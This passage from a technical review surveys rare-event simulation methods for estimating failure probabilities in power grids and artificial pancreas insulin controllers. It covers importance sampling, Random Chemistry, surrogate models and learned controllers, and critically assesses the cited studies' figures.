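In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment and performance, such as brakes and airbags. An estimated failure probability can support a manufacturer's own safety argument, but federal rules do not require one before sale, and no federal agency approves a driving system's estimated crash rate. For automated driving, the regulator relies heavily on mandatory crash reports and its power to order recalls after vehicles are in use.

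The European Union comes closer to setting a numerical target. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but lets manufacturers justify other measures. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles. Testing a simulated car against this criterion would require a model of injuries as well as crashes. Zhao and colleagues came closest by estimating an injury rate, but only for one manoeuvre and a car without learned components.

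## Power grids

Fluctuating demand and wind power can push a transmission line past its limit even when all equipment works correctly. If a line fails, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which can overload and disconnect in turn. Such a cascade can black out a whole region. In a simplified grid model, a formula gives the probability that fluctuations exceed a given limit, but combining thousands of overlapping limits is difficult. No such formula exists for cascades, so engineers have to simulate each one.

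### Sampling a union of rare events

*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2018) estimates the probability that fluctuations in a power grid push the phase difference across at least one line past its limit. The phase difference is the gap in timing between the alternating voltages at the line's two ends, and it grows with the power the line carries. The paper treats the power at the grid's uncontrolled nodes as Gaussian and uses a linear approximation, so every phase difference is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. A table of the normal distribution then gives the probability Pⱼ of exceeding limit j.

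The failure probability p is at least as large as the largest Pⱼ. It is at most the sum of them all, the union bound U, which counts a run twice if it exceeds two limits. The sampler corrects for this double counting:

1. Pick one limit at random, with probability Pⱼ / U.
2. Draw the fluctuations from the base distribution, given that they exceed this limit.
3. Count S, the number of limits that the draw exceeds.
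4. Repeat n times and report the average of U / S.

Step 2 takes little computation. The algorithm draws an ordinary Gaussian vector and replaces its component in the direction of the limit with a draw from the tail of the normal distribution. If a draw x exceeds S limits, the sampler could have generated it using any of them, so it produces x with density P₀(x) × S / U. The draw's weight is the likelihood ratio, U / S. With J limits, S is between 1 and J, so the largest weight is at most J times the smallest.

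For the car that crashes at an error of 5 or more, or −4 or less, no run can exceed both limits. S is therefore always 1, and a single run gives the exact crash probability, 3.2 in 100,000.

Owen and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is at most p(U − p)/n. The relative error is therefore at most √((U/p − 1)/n), which depends on how much the limits overlap but not on how rare the failure is. If U is 20% larger than p, 20 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. A looser bound holds for any pattern of overlap:

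relative error ≤ √((J + 1/J − 2) / (4n))

They applied the sampler to a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, of which 326 fluctuate, and 5,772 phase limits. With a limit of 45 degrees, 10,000 samples gave a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ and a relative error of 0.24%. The table also includes a model of a large part of the European grid, with 509 fluctuating nodes and 7,936 limits.

| Grid and phase limit | Largest single Pⱼ | Estimate of p | Union bound |
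|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, 45° | 3.6 × 10⁻²³ | 3.7 × 10⁻²³ | 4.2 × 10⁻²³ |
| Polish, 36° | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Polish, 26° | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.24% |
| European, 90° | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| European, 36° | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

Sampling made a substantial difference only on the European grid at 36 degrees, where the limits overlap heavily but failure is not rare. On the Polish grid at 45 degrees, the formulas alone had already placed p between 3.6 × 10⁻²³ and 4.2 × 10⁻²³. On three smaller test grids, a single limit accounted for nearly all of p, and sampling was unnecessary.

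The two bounds can also reveal bad estimates. Owen and colleagues tested a rival method that searches along random directions from the average state. On 200 artificial problems with 20 to 500 inputs, its estimates usually fell below the largest single Pⱼ, once by a factor of more than 10³⁰, because very few random directions lead to the nearest failures.

### Adapting the choice of limits

Picking limits in proportion to Pⱼ works badly when many of them nearly coincide. In *Power Grid Reliability Estimation via Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Lukashevich and Maximov (2021) give an example with 1,500 equally likely limits. One stands alone, and the other 1,499 nearly coincide on the opposite side. The lone limit accounts for half of p, but the sampler picks it only once in 1,500 draws. This is almost exactly the worst case of the looser bound, and a relative error of 10% takes about 37,000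 runs. If the lone limit received half of the draws, nearly every run would have the same weight and a few runs would be enough.

Their method learns such a division as it samples. It starts with the original probabilities and adjusts them after every draw. A draw with a large likelihood ratio raises the probability of picking the limits it exceeded, and the algorithm then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The variance is a convex function of these probabilities, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The estimate stays unbiased because the algorithm fixes the probabilities for each draw before making it.

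On a 30-node test grid with a failure probability p of 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, 200 samples gave a relative error of about 11% with the original sampler and below 1% with the adaptive sampler. The gain was smaller on a model of Iceland's grid, where the adaptive sampler needed 13% to 36% fewer samples to get within 50% of p at three of four phase limits, and slightly more at the fourth. The error bars can be too small because they also come from only 200 samples. For a different limit on the Icelandic grid, the original sampler gave an estimate of 3.0 in 10,000 with a printed error of zero, but the reference value was 2.8 in 10,000.

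### What a probability of 10⁻²³ means

The closest limit on the Polish grid is about 9.8 standard deviations from average conditions. If fluctuations were Gaussian and independent from hour to hour, they would exceed a limit about once in 3 × 10¹⁸ years. No record of demand or wind is enough to confirm that the Gaussian curve holds that far out, and this estimate is even more sensitive to the tail than the one in the braking example. If the standard deviation were 10% larger, p would be about 5,000 times higher. If fluctuations tripled in size for one hour in a million, or roughly one hour a century, p would rise to about 5 in ten billion, more than ten trillion times the original estimate.

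The linear approximation also adds error, and small errors matter more in the far tail, although Owen and colleagues cite research that found little benefit in using the full alternating-current equations. On a single line, a 45-degree phase difference occurs at about 10% less power than the linear model predicts. Correcting for this could easily raise p by another factor of thousands.

The relative error of 0.24% does not account for any of this. The estimate still supports the rough conclusion that ordinary fluctuations are very unlikely to exceed the 45-degree limit while all the equipment works. The danger to such a grid comes mostly from unusual weather and broken equipment, which the model does not include.

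### Importance sampling for cascades

In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) describe a cascade as a sequence of stages. At each stage, every component's probability of failing next depends on the state of the grid, and the cascade ends when nothing new fails. They measure blackout size by load shedding, the demand in megawatts that operators have to disconnect.

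Their method, sequential importance sampling, multiplies each component's failure probability p by a factor η, up to a cap, to get a new probability q. Each stage then contributes to the weight:

(product of p/q over components that fail) × (product of (1−p)/(1−q) over components that survive)

With η = 1.5, a cascade with 20 outages gets a weight of about 1/3,300 from the failures alone. Guo and colleagues treat the factor for surviving components as close to 1, which is doubtful for a large grid. If 1,792 lines each had a failure probability of 0.1%, the surviving lines would multiply the weight by about 2.5 at every stage. The simulation can compute the exact factor, so the estimate remains unbiased, but the weights of long cascades could vary widely.

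On a standard 300-node test grid with a load of 24,000 megawatts, 2,000 weighted runs gave estimates close to those from 50,000 crude Monte Carlo runs for blackouts of up to 1,000 megawatts. Crude Monte Carlo produced no larger blackouts. The weighted runs produced blackouts of 1,400 megawatts, with an estimated probability near 10⁻⁸. Raising η to 2 produced some above 2,000 megawatts, with an estimated probability near 10⁻¹⁶.

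These last figures show that the simulated grid can have such blackouts, but give little information about how often they occur. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ from 2,000 runs probably depends on a few runs with weights around 10⁻¹³, and the sample may have missed a more likely sequence of events leading to a blackout of that size.

Guo and colleagues also tested a Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 nodes and a load of 52,000 megawatts. For blackouts of at least 3,000 megawatts, about 6% of the load, importance sampling reduced the variance of the estimated probability by a factor of 20. For blackouts of at least 1,000 megawatts, it raised the variance by 40%, although Guo and colleagues claim an improvement there too in their text. A larger η generally improves the estimates for the worst blackouts and worsens those for common ones.

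Engineers can also apply splitting to cascades by copying those that have already spread. Guo and colleagues mention earlier studies that did this but argue that each stage may still need many runs on a large grid. They propose combining splitting with importance sampling.

### Random Chemistry

Operators normally run a grid so that it survives the loss of any one line. A blackout then requires at least two simultaneous outages, and very few pairs of outages are dangerous. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, searched directly for the dangerous combinations. They used a version of the same Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers and a load of 24.6 gigawatts, and counted a blackout as large if it cut off at least 5% of that load.

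Their search works backwards from a disaster:

1. Disconnect 80 random lines, which nearly always causes a large blackout.
2. Try random subsets of 40 of these lines until one still causes a large blackout.
3. Shrink the set in the same way to 20, 14, 10, 7 and finally 5 lines, starting again if 20 tries at any size all fail.
4. Test the combinations within the last five lines, smallest first, to find a minimal set, one that causes no large blackout if any of its lines stays in service.

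The search takes about 47 simulations to find a dangerous set. As it continues, it finds the same sets again more often, and the rate of repeats is used to estimate how many exist in total. For the Polish grid, this method estimated 540 dangerous pairs out of 4.2 million, and an exhaustive check confirmed the number. It also estimated about 64,000 minimal sets of three.

Let d be one minimal set, L(d) the load it cuts off and pᵢ the probability that line i is out. With mₖ as the estimated number of minimal sets of size k, the contribution of that size to the expected loss is

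(mₖ / number of sets found) × (sum of L(d) × product of pᵢ over the lines in d)

The product is the probability that all the lines in d are out, whatever the other lines do. The formula therefore assumes that further outages don't change the size of the blackout. Rezaei and colleagues tested this assumption on every set of three lines that contains a dangerous pair and found that it raised the estimated total risk by only 0.6%.

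Like the union bound, the formula also counts an outage twice if it contains two minimal sets. Double counting affected 1.4% of the sets of three that contain a dangerous pair. The sampler of Owen and colleagues could remove it, because their proof covers any list of events, not only Gaussian ones.

After a million simulations, Random Chemistry gave a 95% confidence interval of 50.07 to 50.36 kilowatts for the expected loss, while crude Monte Carlo gave 44.5 to 62.8. Rezaei and colleagues report that Random Chemistry is at least 100 times faster, both on this grid and on a 73-node test grid. But after 20 million simulations, its interval was 50.46 to 50.49, entirely above the earlier one. The estimated number of minimal sets of three had changed, and the intervals do not fully account for the uncertainty in that number. The shift of half a percent is harmless here, but it could be larger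 on a grid where sets of three contribute more to the expected loss.

The dangerous pairs accounted for 99% of the risk, and a few lines appeared in many of them. Halving the failure probabilities of three lines cut the total risk by 33%. Rezaei and colleagues had no failure rates for the Polish lines and assigned rates at random, so these figures illustrate the method but don't measure the risk in Poland's actual grid.

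They also found that the risk can fall as demand rises. On the 73-node grid, the risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70% of the normal load. At moderate demand, the cheapest power came from distant generators and filled the long lines close to capacity, while higher demand brought local generators into use.

The simulator's main weakness is its assumption that lines fail independently. A line that fails once a year for an hour has a 1 in 8,760 chance of being out at any given time, so two such lines have about a 1 in 77 million chance of being out together if they fail independently. If one outage in 100 comes from a storm that takes down both lines, that probability is nearly 90 times higher. The simulator also leaves out voltage collapse and faults in the protection equipment, either of which can make a cascade worse.

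### Screening lines after a short fault

A brief short circuit on a line can also overload other lines, even if the faulted line does not stay out of service. The fault makes the generators swing against one another, and the overloads may last for several seconds after it clears. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of these overloads to help operators decide which faults to study in detail. It measures overload as the time each monitored line spends above its limit, summed over the lines.

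The test grid has 118 nodes and 177 lines. Initially, every line is equally likely to fault, and faults last 0.1 seconds on average. Over 15 rounds of 200 runs, the cross-entropy method shifts probability toward the lines and durations that cause the longest overloads. Each round gives 90% weight to the previous proposal distribution, so every line still has at least a fifth of its original probability after all 15 rounds.

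In the main model, the total overload exceeded 10 seconds in about 2 of every 1,000 faults. The cross-entropy estimate took 12,500 runs and about 21 minutes, while crude Monte Carlo took 50,000 runs and 79 minutes. Almada and colleagues point out that these times do not show that the two estimates are equally precise. The times also do not show that the method is fast enough for the real-time use mentioned in the paper's title.

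The choice of model affected the results far more than the sampling method did. The main model adds random disturbances at the ends of the faulted line. Removing them lowered the probability to about 2 in a million and the number of monitored lines with large overloads from 45 to 8. Almada and colleagues chose the strength of the disturbances instead of measuring it, so they present the results as a sensitivity test and a list of lines to examine further. The crude Monte Carlo figure for the model without disturbances is 1.89 in a million. It cannot be a simple count of events divided by runs, because one event in 50,000 runs would give 20 in a million.

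### Machine learning as a surrogate

Planners need to know whether a power system will have enough generation to meet demand, which is called resource adequacy. They usually report the expected hours of shortage per year and the expected energy that customers go without. Batteries and other storage make these values hard to calculate, because every simulated year needs hour-by-hour decisions about charging and discharging.

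Zhang and Tindemans (2025), in *MLMC-based Resource Adequacy Assessment with Active Learning Trained Surrogate Models*, replace most of these simulations with a surrogate. Their method, multilevel Monte Carlo, also corrects the surrogate's bias. If g is the exact result for one simulated year and ĝ is the surrogate's prediction, then

average of g = average of ĝ + average of (g − ĝ)

The surrogate is fast, so it can estimate the first average on the right from a very large number of years. The second average needs the full simulation, but a small sample is enough if the surrogate is accurate, because the differences then vary little.

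The test system has 12 conventional generators, 27 storage units and wind power. It has a single node, so there are no network power flows to calculate, and the surrogate replaces the storage simulation. The surrogate consists of two random forests that predict a day's hours of shortage and missing energy from its 24 hourly margins between supply and demand. Zhang and Tindemans trained it on 730 random days, then added 91 days per round, choosing those for which the trees' predictions differed most. The table compares this with training on random days alone. The last two columns give the speed relative to exact simulation, excluding training time.

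| Training days | How chosen | Training time | Hours of shortage | Missing energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,185 | Disagreement | 14 s | 7 times | 4 times |
| 2,550 | Disagreement | 73 s | 17 times | 13 times |
| 3,285 | Random | 15 s | 6 times | 3 times |
| 14,600 | Random | 72 s | 10 times | 7 times |

Selecting days by disagreement produced a better surrogate with less than a fifth as many simulated days. For estimating the hours of shortage, extending training from 10 rounds to 20 was worthwhile only if the planner needed a relative error below 6.7%.

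The shortages in this test are not very rare, at about 1.75 hours per year. If the surrogate missed a much rarer kind of shortage, a few thousand exact simulations would probably miss it too, and the correction would be too small. Zhang and Tindemans suggest adding importance sampling.

### Learned grid controllers

Machine learning can also control the grid itself. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes learned controllers for tasks such as regulating voltage, managing energy storage and charging electric vehicles. Some methods enforce limits by replacing an unsafe action before it reaches the grid. Others only discourage violations during training, for example with a penalty whenever a voltage strays more than 5% from its normal value.

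Even the enforced limits depend on a model that predicts each action's effects. Su and colleagues warn that errors in this model, or unexpected changes in demand and renewable output, can cause the controller to violate limits that hold in theory. A constraint can instead require the controller to stay within its limits with at least a given probability, but they find that this approach has received little study in power systems. Most of the real-world trials they describe took place in low-risk settings such as building energy systems, while work on power grids relies mainly on simulation.

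None of the failure probabilities in the grid studies above comes from a system with a learned controller, so the studies give no direct evidence of how often such a controller would fail. Ordinary testing would not provide that evidence either. A controller that kept every voltage within its limits for 10,000 independent simulated hours could still, at 95% confidence, fail for up to 2.6 hours a year.

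Adding a learned controller would also rule out the simplest method, the formula for Pⱼ. The controller's actions depend nonlinearly on the fluctuations, so a phase difference would no longer be a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. If the controller is a small ReLU network and the grid model stays linear, engineers could in principle search for dominating points instead. For larger controllers, or for cascades in which the controller reacts at every stage, they would have to simulate the grid and the controller together and use splitting or a learned proposal.

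## Insulin pumps and other medical devices

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas supplies insulin in a repeating loop. A sensor measures glucose, typically every five minutes; a control algorithm predicts future glucose levels and sets a dose; and a pump delivers it. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Many systems are hybrids, in which the patient still requests extra insulin for meals.

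High glucose does most of its damage over years, but glucose below 70 can lead to coma or death within hours. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, use a patient model that shows why low glucose is also harder to correct:

rate of change of glucose = −(a + insulin effect) × glucose + liver production + meal absorption

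Here a is the rate at which the body removes glucose without insulin. The pump acts only through the negative term, so it can lower glucose but not raise it. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues report in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System* that insulin starts to work about 20 minutes after delivery, peaks at around 90 minutes and lasts four to six hours.

Suppose a patient goes to bed at 120 mg/dL with two units of insulin still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The basic forecast is 120 − 2 × 40 = 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Stopping the pump lets the liver's glucose production catch up slowly, but it doesn't remove the two units. During the day the patient could eat something sweet, but a sleeping patient may not notice that their glucose is low.

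Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested an overnight controller that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It stops the pump when the prediction is 80 or lower and can add insulin when it is 150 or higher. The pump restarts once it has been off for 180 minutes in total, or for 120 of the previous 150 minutes, even if the prediction is still low. This limit presumably guards against false readings, since lying on the sensor can make it read too low. Using a falsification tool, the researchers found violations of eight of the ten requirements they wrote for the controller. They left estimating the likelihood of those violations to future work.

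### The 2018 artificial pancreas study

O'Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, set out to estimate how likely a patient's glucose is to fall too low under an artificial pancreas controller. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, which models glucose and insulin with differential equations. Each run has 63 random inputs, of which 61 describe the patient's physiology and two describe eating behaviour. The distribution of meals comes from a US survey. The safety measure is the lowest glucose value in a run, and the run fails if that value is 70 mg/dL or less.

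The experiment used 100,000 samples for each of three virtual patients, drawn from a proposal distribution obtained with the cross-entropy method. This proposal produced 2 to 10 times as many failures as crude Monte Carlo and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 4.

As in the highway study, the number of failures grew more than the precision did. The final estimate needs a quarter to half as many runs as crude Monte Carlo to reach the same precision.

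Such a saving matters less here than it would for a car. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, reports that the simulator needs less than two seconds for a day of closed-loop control. If a failure happened on one day in 10,000, collecting 100 failures by crude Monte Carlo would take about 23 days on one processor, or six hours on a hundred. Crude Monte Carlo becomes impractical only for much rarer failures. At one in ten million, collecting 100 would take one processor about 63 years.

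A fall to 70 is not rare for many patients. In a six-month clinical trial that Zhou and colleagues use for comparison, patients spent 1.75% of their time below 70, or about 25 minutes a day, and 0.33% below 54. Most of these episodes are mild. A rare-event method would be more useful for severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the patient needs someone else's help.

O'Kelly and colleagues report failure probabilities only in graphs, and they neither name the controller nor describe it as learned. The study therefore demonstrates a method but does not provide evidence about how safe learned controllers are.

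### Over-eating and impossible patients

O'Kelly and colleagues report as a weakness that the sampler concentrated on over-eating as the cause of low glucose. Over-eating probably has this effect because the controller responds to a large meal with a large dose of insulin, which outlasts the food. A proposal distribution that concentrates on this failure mode can miss others, such as a night when the patient is unusually sensitive to insulin, and the estimated failure probability is then too low.

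The other weakness is the base distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues first built a model of the whole patient population and drew new virtual patients from it. About 40% of these virtual patients spontaneously entered a dangerous state, a far higher rate than among real patients.

A model that generates the 61 physiological values has to combine them in ways that could occur in a real body, but there are few examples to learn from. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients. A covariance matrix for 61 variables has 1,891 separate entries, and 30 patients cannot determine all of them without further assumptions.

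If impossible patients still made up only one in 1,000 draws and always failed, while real patients failed once in 10,000 runs, the estimated failure probability would be about 11 times too high. An engineer can discard implausible patients, but a real patient with very unstable glucose may look much like an error in the model, so the estimate depends partly on the rule for discarding patients.

### How well virtual patients cover the tail

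A larger UVA/Padova population has 300 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults. Its designers chose them to span the differences between real people. That works for common differences, but if one real patient in 1,000 has some dangerous combination of traits, a random sample of 300 would have about a 74% chance of including no one with that combination.

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated glucose with data from the clinical trial. They chose five trial patients at random, estimated each one's physiological values from ten days of data, and gave the simulated patients the same insulin as the real ones. The UVA/Padova results clustered between 100 and 300 mg/dL and did not reproduce the extremes well. A second simulator, Glucosym, came closer. They suggest that the UVA/Padova model is harder to fit because it is more complex.

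The gap remained when a controller chose the doses. With UVA/Padova and a standard controller similar to the trial's, the simulated patients had glucose below 70 mg/dL for 0.05% of the time, 1/35 of the share in the trial. Some of this difference may come from the controllers or the choice of patients, but a failure probability based on these fitted patients would probably be far too low, and importance sampling would not correct it.

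The version of the model that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used omits exercise, which lowers glucose. A glucose simulator also does not show directly whether a patient needs help. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, a study of glucose meters, covers more than 10,000 simulated patient-years. The study estimated severe hypoglycaemia afterwards, rather than simulating it, with a formula that relates a risk index to the number of severe episodes.

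### Open-source controllers

Most later studies report the share of time that patients spend with glucose below 70 mg/dL, which is different from a failure probability. A patient who spends 1% of the time below 70 might have a mild 14-minute episode every day or one seven-hour episode each month, and the second pattern is much more dangerous.

OpenAPS is open-source software that people with diabetes use to build their own artificial pancreas. Its controller uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. In simulations of five patient profiles by Zhou and colleagues, it kept glucose in range 93.5% of the time on average, with 2.56% of the time below 70 mg/dL and 0.12% below 54 mg/dL.

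Dangerous events were too rare in these simulations to test the controllers thoroughly, so Zhou and colleagues added faults, such as a sensor reading that stops updating. They combined 14 fault scenarios with nine combinations of start time and duration and seven starting glucose levels, for a total of 882 runs. Adverse events occurred in 33.9% of the runs with Glucosym and 39.3% with UVA/Padova. Because the researchers chose the faults, neither figure is the probability of failure in normal operation. Calculating that probability would require weighting each fault by how often it happens.

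Those frequencies are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues counted 1.62 million adverse event reports involving glucose monitors and 1.11 million involving insulin pumps in US records from 2012 to 2021. The reports do not reliably establish causes, and calculating a rate from them also requires knowing how many devices were in use and for how long.

Schmitzer and colleagues simulated AndroidAPS, a smartphone version of OpenAPS, for two days on 30 virtual patients. The median patient spent no time with glucose below 54 mg/dL and was in range all night. But the median doesn't show how the worst patients fared, and the test covers only 60 patient-days. Even if no severe episode had occurred and the days were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of one would be about 5% per patient-day.

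### Tail risk in a learned controller

Commercial devices already make modest use of machine learning. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Tandem's Control-IQ, which uses linear regression to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. Researchers are testing much more complicated predictors.

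*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses five neural networks to predict glucose. Every five minutes, a planner compares possible sequences of doses for the next hour. It simulates each sequence 12 times with random sensor and dosing errors and gives extra weight to the worst 20% of outcomes. The planner uses a form of the cross-entropy method to search for good doses, not to estimate a failure probability.

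With 12 simulations, the worst 20% is only two or three outcomes, so the planner accounts for moderately bad luck but not for rare events. An hour is also short compared with the four to six hours that insulin stays active.

Zhang and colleagues tested the controller on ten virtual patients, with three repetitions each. The table shows the average share of time below 70 for all ten patients and for the worst two. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average for the remaining eight.

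| Condition | All ten | Worst two | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 3.8% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Random errors in doses | 10.3% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Noisy sensor readings | 6.8% | 30.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% of readings missing | 9.2% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Doses delayed by five minutes | 8.6% | 34.0% | 2.3% |

In normal operation, the average time spent with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL meets the clinical target of less than 4%, but the two worst-affected patients spend more than two and a half hours a day below 70. Missing readings raise their time to about nine hours a day and hardly affect the other eight patients. A test on a few typical patients could easily miss the problem.

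Accounting for bad outcomes helped. When the planner minimised only the average cost, time below 70 was 6.1% for all ten patients and 18.4% for the worst two. The improvement is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for it. In a later comparison with other controllers, they also report 7.3% for the worst two instead of 11.0%, and they don't explain the difference.

Much of the controller's behaviour came from a fixed safety rule that limits each dose and how fast doses can change. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the rule altered every dose the planner proposed, by 1.7 units on average. Adapting the limits to each patient reduced the share of altered doses to 72% and the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL to 3.2%. The results therefore describe the planner and the rule together, and the planner alone could be considerably worse.

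None of the figures in the table is a failure probability. The main test covers about 45 patient-days, far too few to estimate how often a rare event occurs. "Worst two" means the worst two of ten particular virtual patients. Of the insulin studies described here, only the 2018 one estimates the probability that a run fails in normal operation.

### What regulators accept simulation for

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a review of the technology, no one has since used animal experiments to design these algorithms. Developers can therefore move from simulation to human trials, but the FDA's decision did not let them substitute a simulated failure probability for those trials. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance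 in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients.

Simulation is also useful for situations too dangerous to create on purpose. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a simulator from Cambridge University that can test lost sensor data, large calibration errors and unannounced meals. Engineers choose these scenarios by hand, so the results show whether a controller can handle them but not how often they will occur.

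The FDA also suggests that manufacturers submit an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Bagheri and colleagues drafted one for a controller that uses a neural network to predict glucose. Their draft makes separate claims about the prediction and the dosing, and requires the developer to specify which patients each claim covers. A failure probability from simulation could serve as evidence in such an argument if the virtual patients resemble the real ones. Do-it-yourself systems such as OpenAPS do not go through regulatory approval.

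Simulations of other devices often examine one specific hazard. *In silico clinical trials for pediatric orphan diseases* cites a modelling framework by Wilkoff and colleagues for patients with pacemakers or defibrillators. The framework assesses the danger that an MRI scanner will heat the electrodes on the device's leads.

Human trials cannot measure very rare failures either. The trial that Zhou and colleagues used gave a closed-loop system to 112 patients for six months, or about 20,000 patient-nights. If a trial of that size recorded no severe overnight episodes, and nights were independent, the risk could still be as high as about 1.5 in 10,000 per night at 95% confidence. At that rate, a single user would have an episode about every 19 years, and a million users would have about 150 episodes a night.
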